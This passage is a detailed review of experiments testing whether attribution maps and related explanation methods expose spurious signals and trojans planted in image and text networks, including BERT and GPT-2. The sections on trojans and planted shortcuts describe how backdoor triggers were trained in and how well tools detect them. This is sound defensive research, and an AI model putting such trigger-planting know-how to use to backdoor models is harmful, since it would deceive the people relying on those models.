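For each image, Adebayo and colleagues computed maps with Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They chose these four because they had ranked highest in an earlier study of theirs on spurious correlations. They also drew the map that a perfect method should, in their view, produce for a spurious model on a tagged image. It gives importance to the signal and to nothing else, and "tag-only map" is a convenient name for it here. Their three measures, one of which has two versions, each compare a pair of maps:

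| Measure | One map | The other map | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, tagged image | Tag-only map | The method highlights a tag that the model uses |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, untagged image | Normal model, same untagged image | Without a tag in the image, nothing in the map would alert a reader |
| False alarm | Spurious model, tagged image | Normal model, same tagged image | A normal model may look spurious |
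| False alarm, against the tag-only map | Normal model, tagged image | Tag-only map | The method highlights a tag that the model does not use |

For the comparison itself they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two pictures look. In its standard form, software slides a small window over both pictures and computes at each position

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

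The $\mu$ terms are each picture's average brightness inside the window, and $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances. The covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ is large when the two pictures get brighter and darker in the same places. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The index is the average over all windows, and identical pictures have an index of 1.

Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They justify these ranges by the very low scores of unrelated images in their test, which were below 0.00023 for two images of random noise and below 0.005 for natural images.

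Unlike photographs and noise, attribution maps can be black over large areas. In a window where both maps are black, all the averages and variances are 0, so only the constants remain and the result is exactly 1. A completely black map, which assigns no importance to any pixel, therefore matches the tag-only map perfectly in every window that doesn't touch the tag. If those windows make up 95 per cent of the picture, the index is at least 0.95. A high value on known-signal detection therefore needs a baseline for comparison.

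### The tag

These are the results for the tag, averaged over images and models:

| Task | Method | Known-signal detection | False alarm, against the tag-only map | False alarm | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| | Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
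| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| | Guided Backprop | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| | Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the known-signal column that attributions can detect a visible signal if the user knows about it. But that column covers only models that rely on the tag. The next column gives the same comparison for models that don't, and the difference between the two shows how well an attribution separates them. For Gradient on dogs, the similarity between the map and the tag-only map is 0.71 when the model relies on the tag and 0.76 when it doesn't. Someone who took a bright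 tag as proof of reliance would therefore wrongly conclude that the normal model relies on it too.

In the other eleven rows the spurious model has the higher score, but often not by much. The lead is 0.01 for SmoothGrad on knees, less than the standard error of either score, and between 0.02 and 0.07 for the remaining methods on dogs. The difference is clearest on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scores 0.67 for the spurious models and 0.46 for the normal ones, a gap about eight times the larger of the two standard errors. So the maps do contain information about the tag on that task, at least for someone who has maps from both kinds of model. The engineer in the knee example has only one model, so can't tell whether a score of 0.5 or 0.6 is what a harmless tag would produce.

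This weakens the paper's advice to confirm a suspected visible signal by checking whether the maps highlight it. It may be some reassurance if the map doesn't highlight the tag, but given the false-alarm figures, a highlighted tag is only weak evidence that the suspicion is right. A better test is to paste the tag onto other images and count how many predictions switch.

It's less clear that the maps of normal models were wrong. Part of a score like 0.76 may come from black areas matching other black areas. The spurious score also misses changes in the output that don't alter the predicted class. A normal model's output could be sensitive to tiny changes in the tag even if the whole tag never changes the predicted class. In that case, a Gradient map would accurately show the local slope, and the mistake would be to infer from it that the model relies on the tag.

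The last two columns both compare a spurious model with a normal one on the same image, but the image contains the tag only for the false alarm measure. The two models treat the tag completely differently, so if a method tracked reliance, adding the tag should move the spurious model's map to the tag and leave the normal model's map on the bones. In eleven of the twelve rows, the maps were more alike with the tag than without it. Adebayo and colleagues take this to mean that the methods are more likely to give false positives than to warn of a defect when the signal is absent. The simpler reading is that a tag attracts attribution from both kinds of model, probably because it is a sharp, high-contrast object.

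Guided Backprop has the highest known-signal score in every task, contrary to earlier findings. It also scores highest in every other column, so its maps look much the same whichever model produces them. Adebayo (2022) reports a likely reason in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments: Guided Backprop maps did not change when he replaced the weights in a network's higher layers with random ones, which destroys most of what the network has learned. The maps still depend somewhat on the model. They are more similar to the tag-only map for spurious models than for normal ones, by 0.20 on hands, 0.13 on knees and 0.07 on dogs, which is the largest or nearly the largest difference in each task.

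The stripes gave similar results to the tag, according to Adebayo and colleagues.

### The blur

The methods did much worse on the blurred background than on the tag, even for a user who knows about the blur. Known-signal detection ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. In every case, the spurious model's map for a blurred image looked more like the normal model's map for the same image than like a map of the background. An auditor who suspected the blur would tend to see an ordinary map and might wrongly drop the suspicion.

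The ideal map for the blur highlights the entire background, but a network doesn't need all of it to recognise blur. A few patches without sharp edges might be enough, or the border between the sharp object and its surroundings. A method that correctly highlighted only those patches would get a low score. This objection to the standard applies less strongly to a tag, because a tag is small.

The paper's appendix also has a discrepancy in the results for hand models that rely on the blur. A separate table for these models has a row labelled "SISM-GT", with values of 0.70 for Gradient, 0.84 for SmoothGrad, 0.49 for Integrated Gradients and 0.92 for Guided Backprop. The paper doesn't define the label. It probably stands for "spurious image, spurious model" compared with the ground truth, in which case the row measures the same thing as known-signal detection, for which the other table gives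 0.13 to 0.21 on hands. The same row in the table for the tag roughly agrees with the main results. The poor result on blur is plausible, since a map shows location and not sharpness, but these numbers are unreliable evidence for it.

### When nobody knows about the signal

The cause-for-concern measure provides the evidence from maps for the claim in the paper's title, which is about unknown signals. Adebayo describes two options for an auditor who doesn't know what the signal is. The auditor can list possible signals and test each one, which works only if the list includes the right one and the method rarely gives false alarms. Or she can look at maps for ordinary images and hope that something seems wrong. The measure simulates the second option by comparing the maps of spurious and normal models on images without the signal.

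Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe, but their numbers don't clearly support this. For every method except Guided Backprop, the cause-for-concern values for the tag lie between 0.32 and 0.42. By their own rule of thumb, that is weak similarity or barely above it, so the maps of spurious models on untagged images differed considerably from those of normal models.

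How much of that difference is due to the tag depends on how much the maps of two normal models differ from each other. Networks that start from different random weights learn different internal features and produce different maps for the same image. If two normal models typically score 0.9, then 0.37 would suggest that something is seriously wrong with the spurious model, but if they also score 0.37, this index detects no trace of the tag in the maps of untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues don't report this comparison, although they trained five models for each condition and could have made it.

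The thesis offers a partial substitute for the missing baseline for hand X-rays. Adebayo computed maps for a single image, such as a handwritten digit, using separate networks trained on digits, on clothing, on birds and dogs, and on a large general collection of photographs. The maps looked very similar, even though most of the networks had never learned anything about digits, but the rankings of the pixels by score were not similar. This shows that the image itself can largely determine how a map looks, even when the underlying scores differ.

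Even with that baseline, the measure would show only whether a difference exists. The engineer would have no normal model to compare with, so she would have to tell from the map alone that something is odd. But a correct map may not look odd. On an X-ray without a tag, a spurious model may well estimate age from the bones, as a normal model does, and an accurate method should then highlight the bones.

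The simulation also covers only the hardest version of the problem, in which the user sees no images that contain the signal. But a user who doesn't know about a signal may still look at images that contain it, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag on the horse photographs. In the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, every pre-puberty X-ray in the contaminated training set has a tag, so an engineer who drew a few dozen images from that set would very probably see one. Her case matches the results for tagged images, which show moderate sensitivity and many false alarms. The cause-for-concern measure applies to an engineer who has only the model and a clean set of test images.

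Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of post-hoc explanation, which depended even more on prior knowledge. TCAV scores concepts, and the user has to supply example images of each one. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV revealed the model's reliance on it, with fewer false alarms than the attributions, but it did poorly with the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. A variant called ACE looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples tried, and it failed with the stripes and the blur.

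The remaining kind of method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image contained the planted signal, a spurious model's ranking put more training images with the signal near the top, so a user who chose such a test image could notice the pattern. A common quality score for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This score rose when the model was spurious, so a user who relied on it would have trusted the defective model more.

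### Scoring explanations with a classifier

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero et al., 2022), a reply from the same year, argues that the three measures are hard to interpret and cannot compare different kinds of explanation, since each kind needs its own index of similarity. The paper uses invented explanations to show the problem. The task was to tell hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted signal. The "ideal" heat map highlights the stripe if the model is spurious and the shape if it is normal. When a spurious model is given an image of the aligned class without its stripe, the ideal map highlights the place where the stripe would be. A second version adds noise to these maps, and a third is only noise.

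| Heat map | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Explainer Divergence Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

The random maps, which contain no information about any model, score 0.965 on known-signal detection. The measure ranks the three versions correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.965 would think the method was excellent. The false alarm measure has a similar problem. The ideal maps for the two models highlight different objects whenever the stripe is present, yet their similarity is 0.990.

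These values are hard to square with the 0.00023 that Adebayo and colleagues found for two images of noise. The formula suggests an explanation. For two independent noise maps with an average near 0, the covariance is also near 0, and the index reduces to

$$\mathrm{SSIM} \approx \frac{c_2}{2\sigma^2 + c_2}$$

The index is close to 0 when the variance $\sigma^2$ is much larger than the constant and close to 1 when it is much smaller. Cardozo and colleagues were probably working in a range where the scores were small compared with the constants, so nearly everything looked alike. Their 0.965 shows that the measure has no fixed zero point and that its values depend on technical settings, but it doesn't prove that the scores of 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag were equally uninformative. The measure's values need to be compared with those of a useless method. The column for normal models in Adebayo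 and colleagues' results partly provides this comparison, which is why it matters more than the rule of thumb about weak and high similarity.

Cardozo and colleagues propose to replace the similarity index with a trained classifier. It receives one explanation and has to decide whether a spurious or a normal model produced it. The idea comes from information theory. Suppose half of the explanations come from spurious models and half from normal ones. Before seeing an explanation, the classifier is uncertain about its origin by exactly one bit. The best possible classifier can reduce this uncertainty by the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ between the two sets of explanations, which is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Its remaining loss is

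$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E_{\text{spurious}}, E_{\text{normal}})$$

where $E$ stands for the distribution of explanations from each kind of model. In practice their classifiers were seldom good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues define the Explainer Divergence Score as the classifier's accuracy. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and the random heat maps duly get 0.512.

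For the real test they used two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. For each signal they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. Explanations from 70 of each kind served to train the classifier, and those from the other 30 of each, on images that it had not seen, served to test it. The heat maps came from Integrated Gradients. The accuracies were:

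| Images and signal | All images | Aligned class, signal present | Other classes, signal present | Aligned class, signal absent | Other classes, signal absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
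| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Heat maps did better than the other explanations on 3dshapes, but rankings of training examples did best on dSprites, scoring 0.80 to 0.89.

The last column is the most surprising. Its images contain no signal and belong to classes unrelated to it, yet the classifier still beat guessing on dSprites and was almost perfect on 3dshapes. This shows that maps of clean images can differ systematically between spurious and normal models, by more than the variation between random seeds. It is better evidence than anything in the original paper on the question that the cause-for-concern measure left open, because the accuracy can be compared with that of guessing. Each accuracy is also for a single map, and an auditor can look at hundreds. If the errors on different images were independent,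 a majority vote over 101 maps would raise accuracy from 0.59 to about 0.97. Errors on maps from the same model are probably not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

Cardozo and colleagues say that the 3dshapes maps show no obvious sign that a person could use. It is unclear what the classifier picked up. One group of networks trained on data with the signal and the other on data without it, which might change the overall strength or texture of their maps. Such a difference would be enough to identify a model's group, but an engineer couldn't learn from it that the problem is a square in the corner.

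Cardozo and colleagues present the score as a test for unknown signals, but "unknown" has a different meaning here than in the example of the engineer. Here it means that nobody tells the classifier where the square is. The classifier learns from the maps of 140 models, each labeled by whether it relies on the square, and is tested on more models with the same square. The researchers describe it as "a trained classifier with sufficient prior knowledge". To build one, an auditor would have to choose a signal, plant it and train dozens of models with and without it. She would then know the signal and could measure the spurious score of the model in question without maps, by pasting the signal onto a few hundred images and running the model on them.

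Training a classifier on maps from models with a square and testing it on maps from models with a stripe would come closer to the engineer's problem. If the classifier still succeeded, the maps would have to contain some general sign that a model has learned a shortcut, and an auditor could look for that sign without knowing the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested on one signal at a time, so their results don't show whether such a sign exists.

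## Planted signals in other images, text and tables

The tag, stripe and blur experiments tested four attribution methods on X-rays and photographs of dogs. Other researchers have planted backgrounds, watermarks, emoji and made-up words, and have tested many more methods. Most of these studies measure how well a map highlights a signal the model uses, but few measure how often it highlights a signal the model ignores. The studies therefore provide more evidence about missed shortcuts than about false alarms.

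### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, who also ran the tag experiments, had reached a more favourable conclusion two years earlier in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They trained a small image network to tell birds from dogs, placing every bird in the training data on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then correctly classified 97 per cent of test pictures that showed sky or bamboo without any animals.

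Adebayo and colleagues computed maps with 15 methods and compared each map with two ideal ones, using the same similarity index as in the later experiments. One ideal map gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The other weights this map by the method's attributions for the background alone, so a method isn't penalized for highlighting only some patches of sky. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the all-background map, and all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the weighted one. Random noise scored about 0.000003. They concluded that the methods identify a spurious background.

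The high scores against the weighted map are weak evidence for this, because each method's target is derived partly from its own maps. An edge detector, which ignores the model, would draw much the same lines in the bamboo with or without a dog in front of it, and might score well too. Guided Backprop scored 0.82, almost the same as Gradient, although its maps barely depend on the network's higher layers. VarGrad (0.98) and a squared version of SmoothGrad (0.89) scored highest against the weighted map but by far the lowest against the all-background map (0.075 and 0.063). Both methods square small numbers, so their maps may have been nearly black, which would make the targets derived from them nearly black too.

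Noise is also a very weak baseline. A more useful one, as in the tag experiments, would be a normal model's map for the same bird on the same sky.

Adebayo and colleagues also flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images, then compared the attribution maps for those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so the researchers doubt that attributions can expose mislabelled examples.

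### Making the model need the signal

For the all-background map to be correct, the network must also ignore the animal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested this by training a network on the same data, and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone, animals alone and both together. A map that highlights the dog may therefore be correct, and the 97 per cent shows only that the network can use the background when there is nothing else.

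Zhou and colleagues changed the labels to remove this ambiguity. Using photographs of two similar bird species, they kept each image's label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so nothing about the birds can predict them. They then altered the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A network that doesn't use the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so any accuracy reliably above that must come from the watermark.

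They planted five signals in this way: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, a change of brightness and a shift in hue. With $r = 0.5$ they trained 100 networks, and 70 of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For those 70 they measured the share of the total attribution that fell inside the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100 per cent, while a random map would score whatever fraction of the image the region covers.

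None of the five methods (Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from a network's internal activations) consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the relevant regions. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. This was clearly better than random, but almost a third of the attribution still went to pixels that Zhou and colleagues considered irrelevant.

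The methods often did better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can classify an image as negative because it has no watermark, and a correct map should then highlight the empty place where one would be. LIME and similar methods hide parts of the image, which makes it easier to hide a watermark than to create one. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any of the alterations could affect. They criticise earlier benchmarks for not doing so, including *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which had found some methods more likely than others to highlight features that matter little.

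In a further experiment, they raised $r$ so that the birds themselves became informative again. There is no single right answer in this case, but Zhou and colleagues derive a minimum from the Shapley value, with the network's accuracy as the payoff to divide. The signal alone gives an accuracy of about 1, the birds alone at most $r$, and neither gives 0.5. Averaging over the two orders of adding them, the signal's share is at least

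$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big] \Big/ (1 - 0.5) = 1.5 - r$$

At $r = 0.8$, for example, at least 70 per cent of the attribution should go to the altered region. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, and Gradient followed the predicted range on images that had the watermark. Zhou and colleagues found no such trend for the other alterations, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. SHAP also gave larger shares of the attribution to more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with faint ones.

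### Trojans and an edge detector

A trojan is a fault that someone deliberately trains into a network so that a trigger in the input forces a chosen output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four of the triggers were small patches, which the researchers pasted at random positions into one in every 3,000 training images. A smiley emoji made the network classify 95.8 per cent of test images as bullfrogs, and a clownfish made it classify 93.3 per cent as albatrosses. The other two patches each worked on only one class. A green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans, and a strawberry made it classify red wolves as geese. Like the spurious score, these success rates directly verify that the network relies on the triggers.

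Casper and colleagues then ran attribution methods on 100 images with patches, using two networks, and computed the correlation between each attribution map and a mask of the patch. (They count 16 methods but list 15.) As a baseline, they ran a simple edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using either network. This is a better baseline than random noise because an edge detector also highlights sharp objects.

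Only Occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Gradient, LIME and three other methods did somewhat better than the detector on average, and the rest did not. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, so it resembles the direct editing researchers use to confirm a shortcut. Its success here may depend on the size of the patch, since Casper and colleagues note that it struggles with very small or very large features and with sets of features.

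The correlation penalises a correct map that highlights only part of the signal, such as the smiley's eyes, just as the similarity index does for the blur. But this applies to every method in the comparison, including Occlusion.

Casper and colleagues make a more basic objection to using attributions to find faults. An attribution needs an image that contains the trigger, and someone who has such images can already see that the network calls them bullfrogs. Without such images, an attribution can't point to the smiley. The study therefore tested nine tools that generate images to provoke a given output, without needing examples of the trigger. People saw the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. No single tool raised their average success rate above 50 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. These tools search for an unknown signal more directly than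 attributions do, but they are far from reliable.

### Made-up words and actors' names

In text, a shortcut can be a single word, and attributions can do much better. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added made-up words to film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single word:** the word "#0" or "#1" determines the label.
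- **Word in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third made-up word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They trained BERT, an early transformer (the design behind current language models), and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. To check that the networks relied on the shortcut, they tested them on texts that all contained it. Networks trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7 per cent right, while networks trained on the original data got 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

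The score is the share of shortcut words among the top-ranked words, using the top one for single-word shortcuts and the top two for the others. The next table gives the score for reviews of about 20 words and for reviews roughly ten times as long.

| Network | Method | Short: single | Short: context | Short: pair | Long: single | Long: context | Long: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
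| | Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| | Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| | Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
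| | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so Gradient returns a list of derivatives for each word. "Length" and "mean" are two ways to turn that list into one score. Taking the length (the root of the sum of squares) finds almost every shortcut in BERT, while taking the mean lets positive and negative derivatives cancel and finds fewer than half. According to Bastings and colleagues, this difference explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who had earlier used means, found single-word shortcuts only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

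Changing the network matters just as much. The best method for BERT typically finds only one of the two words in an LSTM, and multiplying the gradient by the input works well for the LSTM but badly for BERT. A method that worked on single words in an LSTM could therefore badly mislead a developer about a longer shortcut or another network. Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for BERT, and their results support this for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. But each result comes from a single training run. They also don't compare these networks with ones that ignore the made-up words, so we don't know how often the same words would rank highly in a normal model.

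The text experiments of Zhou and colleagues give some evidence on false alarms, though for different kinds of score. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Networks trained on these reviews got over 97 per cent right. Some networks compute attention weights to combine the words of a text, and people often read these weights as importance scores. The articles received 8.6 per cent of the total attention weight and made up 7.9 per cent of the words, so the weights hardly distinguished them from other words. Zhou and colleagues also tested networks that first select a few words and then classify the review from those alone. When only the articles in one half of a review predicted the label, some of these networks missed predictive articles and selected articles from the other half, which did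 not predict it.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural signal, the names of actors. They planted one name in positive film reviews and another in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. When the names appeared in about 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, putting the name from the negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 per cent, and doing the reverse lowered it from 70 to 33 per cent.

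Their detection test has a useful control. They took 1,000 positive reviews, inserted either the bad actor or a random name of the same gender and length, and measured how well the attribution scores separated the planted name from the neutral one. LIME did so better than Integrated Gradients. So did a method of their own, Head-based Token Attribution, which uses the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another. It selects the heads $H$ whose output strongly favours one label, and gives word $i$ the score

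$$\phi_i = \sum_{h \in H} A_i^h \cdot \mathrm{LD}(x_i W^h)$$

Here $A_i^h$ is the attention from head $h$ to the word just before the model answers, $x_i W^h$ is what the head would copy from that word's position, and $\mathrm{LD}$ measures how far the copied information favours one label over the other. The method needs one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000. Switching off the selected heads reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6, which confirms that those heads caused most of the drop.

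This test compares the planted name only with another name, not with the other words in the review, so it leaves open whether a reader who suspected nothing would notice it among words like "boring" and "brilliant". The result fits the earlier pattern, in which attributions carry information about a planted word and the choice of method matters a lot, but it doesn't show that the pattern holds for current language models, which are far larger than GPT-2. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) plants invented facts in language models, but it tests methods that trace a fact to training documents, which is a different task. In image research, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares convolutional networks, which most of the experiments above used, with vision transformers. The ranking of methods changed a lot between an LSTM and BERT, so results for one of these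 image designs may not hold for the other.

### Features that cancel noise

Even when a map is accurate, a highlighted feature that is unrelated to the task is not always a sign of a shortcut. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where such a feature is highlighted without any spurious correlation.

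Suppose a table has two columns. The first, $x_1$, contains the signal $z$, which is 1 or −1 and equals the label, plus some noise $\eta$. The second, $x_2$, contains only the same noise. On its own, $x_2$ predicts the label no better than a coin toss. But a model that subtracts it from $x_1$ removes the noise and gets every label right:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (z + \eta) - \eta = z$$

A feature like $x_2$ is called a suppressor variable. For this linear model and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same attributions:

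| Label | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

In the second row, the feature unrelated to the label has the larger score. The same could happen with X-rays. If some machines take brighter pictures than others, a model could use an empty corner to measure the overall brightness and correct its reading of the bones. The map would then highlight the corner, just as it would if the model relied on a hospital tag there.

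Wilming and colleagues prove that this is common among attribution methods. They let the noise in the two columns differ in size and be only partly correlated. The best classifier then gives $x_2$ a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ for each unit of weight on $x_1$, where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is $-2.4$ times that of the informative feature. Gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise is correlated. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had reported the same for several of these methods in simulations. Wilming and colleagues concede that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice.

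Some methods, such as Pattern, do give the suppressor a score of 0. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output across the dataset. In the example above, the output equals $z$, which is unrelated to the noise, so $x_2$ scores 0 and $x_1$ scores 1. Wilming and colleagues consider this correct because they define an important feature as one that is statistically related to the label.

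A score of 0 for $x_2$ is wrong, though, for predicting the model's output. If someone changes $x_2$ from 3 to 5 in the first row and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output falls from 1 to −1 and the predicted class flips. Gradient and SHAP reflect this dependence, but Pattern does not. No single score for $x_2$ can serve both purposes here, because predicting the output requires −1 per unit of change and the other purpose requires 0.

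Editing the input shows that the model relies on $x_2$, but the model has a good reason to do so. Whether $x_2$ is a spurious signal also depends on whether it predicts the label in the training data, and checking that requires the data but no attribution. A suppressor can still be a weakness. If another hospital blacked out the corners of its X-rays, $x_2$ would always be 0, and the model would return 4 and 2 for the first two rows and put both patients in the positive class.

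Suppressors also complicate the results of Zhou and colleagues, who treat any attribution outside the altered region as a mistake because only that region carries information about the label. But a network could detect that part of a photograph has been brightened by comparing it with the rest. The network would then depend on pixels outside the region, and a correct map would highlight them. This could explain part of the shortfall for brightness and hue, but it is less likely to explain the shortfall for watermarks, which a network can recognise without the rest of the image.

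### Which signals researchers plant

Researchers can disagree about what a correct map should look like even after verifying that a model relies on a planted signal, as they did over the birds and dogs. They also need a mask or a list of words to score a map against, so they tend to plant signals with a definite location, the kind that attributions are best suited to reveal. Casper and colleagues tested attributions only on the four patches. Four of their other trojans respond to the style of the whole picture, such as a texture like elephant skin, and have no location to highlight. Bastings and colleagues chose words partly because highlights can show them, and doubted that a reader could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

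The signals are also unusually strong. Most determine the label completely, and Casper and colleagues point out that networks learn trojans so strongly that finding them may be much easier than finding real faults. A weaker signal planted by Eshuijs and colleagues still lowered accuracy by 4 points on reviews where it pointed to the wrong label. The signal was a name that appeared in only 0.1 per cent of the training reviews, and one in five of those carried the opposite label. The experiments provide little evidence on whether attributions would reveal such a weak signal.

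*AttributionLab* (2023), a benchmark with entirely synthetic data and networks, defends such settings as a laboratory test before a method goes into use, though it acknowledges that they may look primitive. This is reasonable if we treat failures as stronger evidence than successes. If a method misses a bright watermark that the model depends on entirely, we have little reason to trust it with a faint one, but finding the bright watermark doesn't show that it would find anything subtler.

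Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers run this kind of test themselves by planting a known signal in their own data, training a model that has to use it, and checking whether their chosen method highlights it. Developers then don't have to guess whether a result for BERT applies to their own network. The test requires at least one extra training run, and developers still have to think of a signal that resembles the one they are worried about.

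## User studies of whether people spot a flawed model

A formula that compares two attribution maps can't establish whether a person looking at one of them would notice a problem with the model. Much of the optimism that people would notice comes from an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier and asked 27 graduate students about it, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning.

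The classifier was trained to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three judges read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

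| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

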